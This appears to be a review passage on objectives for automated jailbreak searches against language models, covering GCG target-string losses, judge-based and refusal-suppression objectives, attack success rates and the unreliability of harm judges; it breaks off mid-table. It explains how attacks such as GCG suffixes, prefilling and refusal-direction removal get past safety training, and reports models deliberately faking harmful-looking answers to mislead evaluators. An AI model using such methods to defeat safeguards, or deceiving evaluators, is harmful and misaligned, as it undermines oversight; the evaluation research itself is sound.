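# Target-string and semantic objectives for eliciting unwanted behaviour from language models

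## What a search for unwanted behaviour optimises and what it measures

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and researchers test that training by searching for prompts that make it fail. A program can do much of this search by altering a prompt, scoring the result, keeping the alterations that improve the score, and repeating. The researcher chooses the score, which is the objective of the search. It can measure how likely the model is to open its answer with a particular sentence, how harmful a second model rates the answer, how strong the model's internal signal for refusal is, or how widely its possible answers vary. A prompt that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another. The choice also matters outside research, because governments and companies increasingly build evaluations of this kind into their risk management, as Che, Casper and colleagues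 (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

### How a model produces a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. One token joins the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

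P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Twenty tokens at 0.8 each give only about 1%. A model can therefore be almost certain to agree to a request and still be unlikely to use any particular wording.

A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose each token of the response. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It gives the same response nearly every time, and researchers treat that response as an estimate of the model's single most likely one. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different responses. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while setting it near zero makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

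Chatbots normally sample their responses, but most research on resisting attacks scores a single greedy response. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice as unrealistic in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. If a model gives a harmful response to some prompt one time in a hundred, it may look safe under greedy decoding, yet a million uses of that prompt would produce about ten thousand harmful responses.

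### Refusal, jailbreaks and circuit breakers

A model trained only on large amounts of text will continue almost any text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse requests that break their rules. A refusal is any response that declines a request, whether on safety grounds or because, for example, the task is beyond the model or the question lacks detail. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals and found that safety refusals were more similar to one another inside the model than to the other kinds. Jailbreak research deals with safety refusals. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

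Jailbreaks are possible partly because refusal training leaves much of a model unchanged. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), one direction in that space separates the requests that a chat model refuses from those it answers. Removing this direction from the activations largely disabled refusal in the models tested, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. This suggests that a model still has the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses.

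Circuit breakers are a defence that starts from the same observation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that once an attack gets past the initial refusal, an ordinary safety-trained model can continue into harmful content unhindered. Their method therefore trains the model's activations directly. On harmful responses, it pushes them away from their original directions until the two are at right angles. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to the original. A model with a circuit breaker may begin a harmful answer and then lapse into incoherence, so a promising first sentence gives a search only weak evidence about what comes after it. On a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests fulfilled, averaged over nine attacks and a condition without any attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while a standard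 score for conversational quality barely changed.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, which took patience and ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work with a method they named greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). The search leaves the user's request unchanged and edits a string of tokens placed after it, called the suffix.

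Text is difficult to search because a program can only swap one token for another, whereas it can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps. It also can't try every combination. Che and colleagues remark that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe.

GCG gets round the difficulty by roughly estimating which token changes would improve the score and then testing them. It computes the gradient of the score at each position in the current suffix, which estimates in one calculation how the score would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there. Because the estimate is rough, the algorithm uses it only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then builds a batch of candidate suffixes, each differing from the current one by a single token picked at random from the shortlists. It runs the model on every candidate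 to get the exact score, keeps the best, and repeats the process from there. To find one suffix that works for many requests, it adds up their scores. The gradient step needs the model's weights, so the search runs on open models or models that the tester controls, although some of the suffixes it found also worked on commercial chatbots of the time.

In the original version the score is a loss, a number to be made small:

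L(x) = −log P(y* | x)

Here x is the prompt with its suffix, and y* is a target text, an opening sentence in which the model agrees to the request. The loss falls as that sentence becomes more probable. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that begins by agreeing will probably go on to do what was asked, but it often does not.

The procedure can use other losses. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) keeps the search but replaces the score with the strength of the model's activations along the refusal direction, which requires no target text. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) also keeps GCG's main steps, but bases the score on a judge's ratings of the model's own responses. In this literature, a judge is a model or rubric that decides whether a response counts as harmful.

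The aim need not be harmful either. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, first computed how a model's activations change when someone adds a direction associated with answering in German, and then searched for a suffix that produces the same activations from the input alone. The suffix reproduced the effect almost perfectly. Akar then used the same method to suppress refusal. The search met its objective, but the measured success depended on the check. It was high by a check for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and only partial by the stricter classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

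### Objective, search method, intervention and measure

An attack usually has a single name, which covers four separate choices. The objective is the quantity the search is meant to raise or lower. The search method is the procedure for doing so, such as GCG, a second language model that keeps rewriting the request, or random variation. The intervention is the part of the system the search may change: a suffix, the whole request, the sampling settings, the activations, or the weights. The measure is the test researchers apply afterwards to decide whether the attack worked.

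Published comparisons often vary several of these at once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one such comparison, between GCG and a newer method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for the newer method. However, the newer method drew 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, whereas GCG had a single response. If each response to a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. The intervention, the search and the number of tries all differed, so the gap in success rates cannot show which method is the better attack, or why.

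Chouldechova and colleagues also ran a simpler test on the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, sampling fifty responses to each of 160 unmodified requests. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of seventeen jailbreak methods had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge and a similar number of tries. Much of the apparent strength of the jailbreak prompts may have come from sampling many times. Some of the requests were also fairly innocent, which raises the success rate even without an attack.

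Smaller differences in setup also affect success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable choices of chat formatting, numerical precision and token filtering, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A fair comparison of two objectives therefore has to hold the search method, intervention, measure and computing budget fixed, and even then a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one objective is better.

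The intervention limits what a negative result can show. A search over prompts finds some of a model's bad responses but can't prove that it has found the worst. Che and colleagues therefore treat the results of input tests as a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and propose complementing them with tests that alter activations or weights. Those tests need deeper access to the model, but they directly represent the threat from someone who has downloaded it.

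### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which a stated judge counts the attack as successful, given a stated number of samples. The name is slightly misleading because the rate counts requests, not individual attempts. A request can count as a success even if a thousand attempts on it failed and only one worked.

An invented example shows how much the two conditions matter. There are ten requests, each with an attack prompt already attached. The model gives a harmful response every time for four of them, in one response out of ten for another four, and never for the last two. Two judges assess the responses. One makes no mistakes, and the other flags every harmful response but also one harmless response in twenty.

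| | One response per request | Ten responses per request, any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without errors | 44% | 66% |
| Judge that flags 1 in 20 harmless responses | 47% | 80% |

These are expected values, and the model and prompts are the same in every cell. The second judge's small flaw adds 3 points to the rate with one response and 14 with ten, because each further response is another chance for it to err. With ten responses, each of the two requests on which the model never misbehaves has a 40% chance of being counted as a success by this judge. If a request counted as a success only when all ten responses were harmful, the rate would drop to 40% with either judge.

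Many judges are language models that sample their verdicts, which adds some randomness to the scores. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) rescored the output of four attacks on open models, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Systematic error is more serious. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that on responses produced under attack, leading judges agreed with human labels no better than chance on average. Success rates are also subject to ordinary statistical noise. With 75 successes in 150 requests, a typical size for these test sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

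### Four families of objective

A target-string objective rewards the likelihood of one fixed output text, usually an affirmative prefix, the agreeable opening sentence that the original GCG targeted. A judged-harm objective rewards responses that a judge rates as harmful. It is one of the semantic objectives, which reward what a response means or does, whatever its wording. A refusal-suppression objective rewards the absence of refusal, either in the text or in the activations. A distributional objective rewards some property of the many responses a model might give to a prompt. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, for example, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) spread the model's probability over many different first tokens so that repeated sampling would turn up rare responses.

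The families of objectives overlap. Geisler and colleagues seek to raise a judge's average rating over the model's whole range of responses, which makes their objective both judged-harm and distributional. They also ask whether an objective is consistent, meaning that a better score always makes the intended outcome more likely. The answer depends on the intended outcome. Optimising the refusal signal is sensible for a tester who only wants to know whether refusal can be switched off. It is doubtful for a tester who wants to know whether the model could guide someone through a dangerous procedure without mistakes, since a model that has stopped refusing may still give a vague or wrong answer. A high rating from a judge does not show that the model could do this either, unless the judge can tell a correct procedure from a plausible one.

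## Compliance, harmful content and capability are different outcomes

A response counted as a successful jailbreak may show that the model complied with the request, that it wrote something harmful, or that it can carry out the harmful task correctly. Judges differ in which of these they look for, and many look for none of them very precisely. Two attack success rates can therefore measure different outcomes.

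### Definitions

A model complies when its response attempts the request instead of declining it. The quality of the attempt makes no difference.

A response contains harmful content when it includes material that could hurt someone if a person read, published or acted on it. Tone is a poor guide to whether content is harmful. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

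A response shows capability if using it would accomplish the harmful task. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for tasks that involve a procedure: the response must address the harmful aim, get its facts right, give its steps in a workable order, and be complete enough to use. To conclude that the model itself has the capability, two more conditions must hold. The substance must come from the model rather than the prompt, and the model must be able to produce it repeatedly, because guesses are sometimes right.

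A model can comply with a harmful request and still produce nothing useful or dangerous. Its response can also be harmful without demonstrating capability, as when instructions endanger the person who follows them because the steps are wrong.

The gaps between these outcomes can be large. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied three checks to the same attacks. The first is only a search for stock refusal phrases, so it roughly measures compliance. The second uses the HarmBench classifier to test whether a response is an instance of the harmful behaviour. The third adds tests of coherence and relevance and, depending on the request, compares the answer with an expert's reference answer or runs the code. The table gives the success rates of a version of GCG under each check.

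| Model | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 44% | 27% | 12% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 77% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 70% | 57% | 31% |

Mei and colleagues wrote or adapted these requests because existing checks handle them badly, so the drop is probably steeper than on an ordinary test set.

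### Hard cases

The definitions give the following verdicts on five kinds of response that judges often disagree about.

| Response | Complies | Harmful content | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then gives nothing | No, though it does not refuse | No | No |
| Mocks the request or drifts off topic | No | Usually not | No |
| Confident, detailed and wrong | Yes | Depends on the error | No |
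| Opens with a refusal, then answers properly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if correct |
| Correct, but any search engine gives it | Yes | Yes, though it adds little | Yes, for an easy task |

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of compliance without harmful content. The response cheerfully accepts a harmful request but then only repeats the question in fragments. Two existing graders gave it the maximum score as a jailbreak.

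Sarcastic and off-topic answers are hard to classify with a yes-or-no verdict because they contain no refusal either. In one example from Mei and colleagues, a model responds to a request for hateful text by arguing against hatred. In another, it starts on the subject and then moves to something unrelated. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) instead proposes five classes: refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes.

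Whether a wrong answer is harmful depends on what happens when someone relies on it. Malicious code that doesn't run does nothing, but a wrong drug dose can kill. Neither answer shows that the model can do what the user asked.

A check for refusal phrases can also make the opposite error and miss a harmful response, as when a model refuses and then answers anyway. Mei and colleagues had experts review 200 responses, and the experts considered 90 harmful. The check missed 50 of those 90. All 50 must have contained a refusal phrase, because the check rejects a response only when it finds one.

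Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes the answers easy to mark and safe to publish. Full marks on their benchmark show capability at tasks of about that difficulty, but are little evidence of capability at tasks that require scarce expertise, which are the main concern in tests of dangerous capabilities.

### StrongREJECT and the empty jailbreak

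By early 2024, many papers were reporting jailbreaks with success rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the more surprising results, a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into a language with few speakers, but the complete responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The original paper had illustrated its result with a truncated response that looked like the beginning of a real answer.

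StrongREJECT was their remedy. It consists of 313 forbidden questions and an automated evaluator, which comes both as a rubric for a general-purpose language model and as a small trained model. With the rubric, a language model reads the question and the response, reasons about them, and gives three ratings. One records whether the response is a refusal (1) or not (0). The other two grade how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and the evaluator rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The final score is:

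score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal always scores 0. A response that agrees but then gives nothing also scores 0, because it gets the lowest grade for both specificity and being convincing. A response that does not refuse and gets 5 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models under seventeen jailbreak methods, and used the median rating as the ground truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's scores differed from the human ones by 0.08 on average, while those of a refusal-phrase check differed by 0.58. The phrase check's ranking of the jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to favour the methods that people rated lower. The correlation was 0.85 for the rubric and 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier.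 In Mu's later comparison with human labels, the rubric came second of six evaluators.

When Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods through the benchmark, a few were highly effective, but most did not produce good answers to the forbidden questions. One explanation is that the attacks damage the model's ability to answer. An ordinary attack can't test this, because a poor response might mean the model was either unwilling or unable to answer well. To remove willingness as a factor, they applied the attacks to forbidden questions put to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to 171 harmless general-knowledge questions put to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that had most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

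The loss of quality is good evidence that an attack can get a model to respond while making it less able to help. The link between quality loss and willingness is less certain, because the study measured willingness by the absence of refusal phrases. An attack that makes a model produce gibberish would score as very successful on that measure, which would create part of the link by itself. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later measured the damage on questions with known answers and found accuracy losses of up to 92%.

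### Convincing answers that are wrong

StrongREJECT catches empty answers well but has more trouble with false ones, because it rates how convincing an answer is and a fluent falsehood can be very convincing. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some models deliberately respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains errors that make it harmless in practice.

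The main experiment gave each model a harmful request and told it that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once. It could sacrifice honesty by faking an answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by answering properly. The model reasoned about the choice, picked an option and responded accordingly. Out of more than 80 models, many of the leading ones tended to fake answers. This tendency varied unpredictably even among models from one developer: Grok 3 almost never faked, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. Panfilov and colleagues found no clear cause in the type of training, the use of step-by-step reasoning or a general tendency to lie. More capable models were better at faking but not reliably more inclined to do it.

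This set-up measures which option models prefer when the prompt spells out the choices. It does not show how often models fake answers when someone asks them for something harmful, so we can't use it to estimate how many published jailbreaks were fakes.

A separate test examined whether judges would notice deliberate flaws in harmful-looking answers. The researchers instructed models to write such answers, removed the outright refusals, and passed the rest to standard judges, including the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and StrongREJECT. All of the judges mistook flawed answers for harmful ones, and did so more often when a stronger model had written them. Llama Guard appeared to do best only because it also misses a lot of genuinely harmful text.

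Wu and colleagues tested evaluators on 154 answers from the same research, all written by models that had chosen to give fake answers. Five evaluators accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT accepted the most. Wu and colleagues' own evaluator, SEAV, checks each step of an answer against web searches and then checks the order of the steps. It accepted 42%, or 18% with a different language model as the judge. Some of these acceptances may have been correct, because nobody verified that every answer was false, and a model that tries to write a flawed procedure may write a sound one by accident.

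Another of their tests avoids this uncertainty by using harmless how-to guides. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on, like painting a wall before filling the holes. Each step remained true. StrongREJECT had accepted 136 of the original guides and rejected only 2 of them after the rearrangement. SEAV rejected 61% of those it had accepted.

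The faked answers were easier to detect from the model's activations. Panfilov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, on examples of the model stating facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. In three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probe flagged over 99% of the faked answers to harmful requests and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary ones. To check that the probe was detecting dishonesty and not just a dangerous topic, they also tested it on mathematics problems rewritten to have harmful themes, because anyone can check the answers. On these problems, the probe still worked for larger models, though less well, and failed for small ones. Using it also requires access to the model's activations.

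Fake answers can mislead an automated search as well as a human reader. In one experiment, a system prompt instructed the model to fake its answers to harmful requests while a GCG search ran against it. The search found suffixes whose outputs the HarmBench classifier rated as harmful, but the probe classified 96% of those outputs as fake.

Many wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge rather than deliberate faking. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun et al., 2025) tested four models, without jailbreaks, on knowledge from criminal manuals and forums. On open questions, the models produced only about 17% to 28% of the expected keywords. On true-or-false questions they scored 62% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%. These models could write fluently about the subjects, and jailbreak studies had reported high success rates on models of the same generation. However, the models date from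 2024 and early 2025, and counting keywords penalises correct answers that use different words.

Guessing could account for most of the rise in multiple-choice scores that Yan and colleagues took as a sign of considerable latent knowledge. The models saw each question three times, with its four options in a different order each time. GPT-4o answered 55% of the questions correctly all three times. When Yan and colleagues counted every question that a model got right at least once, scores rose to between 82% and 84%. The chance of at least one correct guess in three is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, so a model that knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 81%.

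In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced all the real information in harmful answers with made-up information but kept the malicious tone. They tried five judging methods, each with four language models. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the judge still called more than half of the answers jailbreaks, and one method called at least 98% of them jailbreaks with every model. As with the fragments and fakes described above, the judges responded largely to how an answer sounded.

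Wu and colleagues also applied SEAV to 245 multi-step responses that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected none of the responses from one benchmark and 22%, 35% and 51% of those from the other three. These rejections are disagreements with the original labels, not confirmed mistakes. SEAV can also be too lenient, since it passed some answers that left out the quantities and other details a person would need.

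### When compliance is the right measure

A developer may decide that its model should not attempt a certain kind of request. Any attempt then breaks the policy, even if the answer would not have worked. A test of correctness would record a botched weapons recipe as a failed jailbreak, although the safeguard had failed. Wu and colleagues accept this objection to their own method and suggest counting every response other than a refusal as a safeguard failure for such requests. Their examples include sexual material involving children, synthesis routes for weapons of mass destruction and threats against identifiable people.

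The text of a harassing or hateful message is itself harmful, so there is no procedure to verify and little reason to separate harmful content from capability. A test of factual accuracy would mark down a fake news story for the falsehood that makes it harmful. StrongREJECT's six categories include one for hate and harassment and another for disinformation. An evaluator that checks whether procedures are correct would be unsuitable for much of the material in these two categories.

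Measuring compliance also has practical advantages. Checking whether a dangerous procedure is correct requires someone who knows the right answer or an expensive substitute such as SEAV, which needs about eight language model calls and five searches per response, at roughly $200 per thousand responses. A failure to refuse can be an early warning, because an attack that now produces nonsense may produce correct answers from the developer's next, more capable model if that model is trained to refuse in the same way.

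Mei and colleagues argue instead that safety work should concentrate on responses that are factually correct or that someone could act on, because false alarms draw researchers away from real threats. Like the choice of objective, the choice of which outcome to measure depends on what the tester needs to find out.

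## Aiming at a fixed opening sentence

The original GCG search, and many of the attacks derived from it, aim at an affirmative prefix, usually a word of agreement followed by a restatement of the request. If its tokens are y*₁ to y*ₖ, and x is the whole prompt, the loss splits into one term for each token:

L(x) = −log P(y* | x) = −log P(y*₁ | x) − log P(y*₂ | x, y*₁) − … − log P(y*ₖ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₖ₋₁)

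Each token of the prefix adds to the loss, and less likely tokens add more. With natural logarithms, a prefix with a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51, and one with a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of zero, the model is certain to begin with the prefix. The loss does not depend on what the model writes after the prefix.

### Why researchers chose this target

The loss takes little compute to calculate. A program runs the model once on the prompt and prefix together and reads off the probability of each token. It doesn't have to generate a response, which may run to hundreds of tokens, or have a judge rate one. The loss is also differentiable, so GCG can use its gradient to shortlist token swaps.

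Zou and colleagues considered aiming at a complete harmful text instead. They decided against it because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign higher probability to others than to the one the researcher wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many. An opening sentence fixes only how the answer begins, and the model generates the rest. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that starts by agreeing to a request often goes on to comply.

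They also decided against the shortest possible target, a single word of agreement. A suffix could make that word likely by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke, which a model will readily agree to tell. They restated the request in the prefix to keep the model on topic. They therefore recognised from the start that a search could satisfy this kind of objective without eliciting the intended behaviour.

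The target worked well on the models of the time. A single suffix, optimised on 25 requests, succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with a Vicuna model and 84% with a Llama 2 model. Success meant a reasonable attempt at the task, so these figures measure compliance more than harm.

### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this success occurs because safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's responses and left the rest nearly as it was.

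When Qi and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 a set of 330 harmful instructions, it opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 69% of the instructions. When they started its response with a short refusal phrase and let it continue, that figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe just by learning how to begin a refusal. The probabilities that the chat and base versions assign to each token of a harmful answer also differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

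The product rule for probabilities shows why this is fragile. For a harmful response h with tokens h₁ to hₙ,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make the whole product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor may stay as large as before, and it is the only one that matters once something gets the model past the first token.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful response. People who write example responses do not begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own responses, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for them to penalise.

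A tester who controls a model can write the first tokens of its response and let it continue, which is called prefilling. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama 2 with the beginnings of harmful answers, and its rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42% with five tokens and 57% with forty. They then trained the model further on responses that start out harmful and turn into refusals, which reduced the rate with forty tokens to 4.5%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, also fell from 66% to 19%. The extra training included no GCG suffixes, so this drop is good evidence that the attack had been exploiting shallow safety training.

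Getting the model to begin with the target opening may not fully explain why GCG suffixes work. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than a thousand of them on a small Gemma 2 model. When the response was prefilled with the opening, most of them made the attack more effective than random suffixes did. They must therefore have affected what came after the opening, although they had been optimised only to produce the opening itself.

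### An inconsistent objective

The objective can favour a prompt that elicits less harmful behaviour, as an invented example shows. Prompt A makes the model open with the prefix 60% of the time, but only 5% of those responses are harmful and the rest of its responses, without the prefix, are all refusals, so 3% of its responses are harmful overall. Prompt B produces the prefix only 10% of the time, but 30% of all its responses are harmful.

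| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that open with the prefix | 60% | 10% |
| Loss | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Harmful responses | 3% | 30% |

The objective is inconsistent because A has the lower loss even though B is ten times as likely to produce harm. The search therefore keeps A. At least two thirds of B's harmful responses do not begin with the target sentence, so the loss does not count them.

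Write p for the probability of the prefix, a for the share of responses with the prefix that are harmful, and b for the share of the others that are harmful. Then

P(harm | x) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a and b were fixed, with a larger than b, raising p would always raise the probability of harm, and the objective would be consistent. Shallow safety training brings a model close to this situation, because b is nearly zero and a can be large. But the search changes the prompt, which also changes a and b. A suffix that makes the prefix almost certain may also disrupt the model's output too much for it to give a useful answer.

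Geisler and colleagues criticise the objective as inconsistent, and add that attackers usually do not tailor it to the model they are attacking. The objective amounts to maximising a judge's average score when the judge rewards only responses that open with the prefix. The inconsistency disappears when the tester wants an exact string.

### Low loss and failed attacks

The loss can be a poor guide to whether the model will produce the prefix. For example, suppose that under one prompt, the first token of a twenty-token prefix has a probability of 5% and each of the others 99%, while under another prompt, every token has a probability of 85%. The losses are almost the same, at 3.19 and 3.25. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reproduces the whole prefix under the second prompt. Under the first, it will most likely begin with a refusal, but the search would rank that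 prompt slightly higher because its loss is lower.

*AmpleGCG* (2024) found that in a GCG search against Llama 2, some suffixes with a low average loss failed because the loss on the first token was much higher than on the rest, so the model tended to open with a refusal. Many suffixes with a higher loss succeeded, although those with a lower loss were still more likely to work.

Two other studies suggest that the loss becomes less informative towards the end of a search. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) found that suffixes with a high loss generally failed on a Vicuna model, but that a low loss did not separate successful suffixes from unsuccessful ones. In *Don't Say No* (2024), the most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either at the final step or over the whole search. GCG normally keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, so it can discard better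 ones it has already found.

### Eight hundred attacks labelled by hand

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) showed in *AdvPrefix* that attacks often fail even when the model begins with the prefix, so a search that misses the opening may not be the only cause of these failures. They used GCG with the standard prefix to run 800 attacks on four models, based on 50 highly harmful requests, and labelled every response by hand. A response counted as a success only if it accepted the request, answered it completely, and stayed on topic with realistic detail.

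They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete responses and unfaithful ones. In an incomplete response, the model agrees and then stops or backs out. In an unfaithful response, it continues with something other than what the user asked for. One such response gave advice on planting seeds when the request was about planting a bomb on a plane.

The attacks failed roughly 90% of the time on every model, but in different ways. The table gives the outcomes of their main experiment, as scored by an automated judge they built for the purpose.

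| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% |

Llama 2, the oldest of the four, mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but its responses usually drifted into something harmless. A check for refusal phrases would have made Gemma 2 look like the easiest model to attack, although attacks on it had the lowest success rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover after producing the standard prefix, but this is a conjecture.

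Lowering the loss changed how the attacks failed without making them much more successful. Direct refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful responses became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

Zhu and colleagues then skipped the search and prefilled the standard prefix, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but most responses still failed, and the success rate was not much higher than under GCG. So a better search for the same prefix would not have solved the problem by itself, though it could still have helped by finding suffixes that also influence what follows the prefix.

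This seems to conflict with the result of Qi and colleagues, who obtained harmful responses more than half the time by prefilling Llama 2. However, they prefilled the beginnings of actual harmful answers, whereas the standard prefix contains only an agreement to help and a restatement of the request. They also judged whether a response was harmful, without requiring it to be complete and faithful.

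### Misspecified and overconstrained

Zhu and colleagues describe the objective as misspecified and overconstrained. It is misspecified because it rewards responses the tester doesn't want. The probability of the prefix is the sum of the probabilities of every response that begins with it, including those that stop there, turn into a refusal or go off topic. A search can raise that sum by making any of these responses more likely.

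The same fault appears in attacks that do not search for prompts. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes an attack that flips a few bits in a model's stored weights. When the attack aimed only at agreeable opening words, some of the altered models repeated themselves until the output was nonsense, and others agreed and then refused. This is further evidence that the objective, rather than GCG, causes the fault.

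The objective is overconstrained because it requires wording that the model might never use otherwise. Llama 3 rarely starts a response with "Sure" and often starts with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues dropped the first word from the standard prefix, GCG reached a lower loss on Llama 3, so the original wording had made the search harder. Success rates stayed the same or improved only slightly.

The ideal objective would add up the probabilities of all the responses that count as harmful:

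L(x) = −log Σ P(y | x), summed over every harmful response y

This loss is consistent by definition, but nobody can compute it because there are far too many possible harmful responses. The loss on a fixed prefix is a crude but computable substitute.

### Judges compared with the human labels

Zhu and colleagues also used the 800 labelled responses to compare their own judge with three existing ones, from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

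| Judge | Average over four models | Gemma 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.6% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 91.8% | 86.0% |

The agreement rates are weak evidence that the judges are accurate, because most of the attacks had failed and a judge can agree with most of the labels just by recognising failures. On Gemma 2, where only about 10% of attacks had worked, a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed with the labels about 90% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. The existing judges erred by counting failed attacks as successes, which inflated the success rate on Gemma 2 to as much as nearly 40%.

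The judges' errors came from incomplete and unfaithful responses, which newer models produced more often. All three existing judges classified the advice on planting seeds as unsafe. None of the judges mistook a direct refusal for a success. Zhu and colleagues think that earlier judges did well on older models because those models mostly either refused plainly or gave properly harmful responses.

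### Better opening sentences

Zhu and colleagues kept the fixed opening but chose it more carefully. Their method, AdvPrefix, selects a prefix for each combination of model and request by two criteria. Given the prefix, the model should usually go on to answer completely and faithfully, which reduces misspecification. The prefix should also be fairly likely under the model before any search begins, which makes the objective less constrained. A variant accepts any of several prefixes and adds up their probabilities.

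The table compares success rates for the standard prefix and a selected prefix when GCG generated the entire prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request.

| Model | Standard prefix | Selected prefix |
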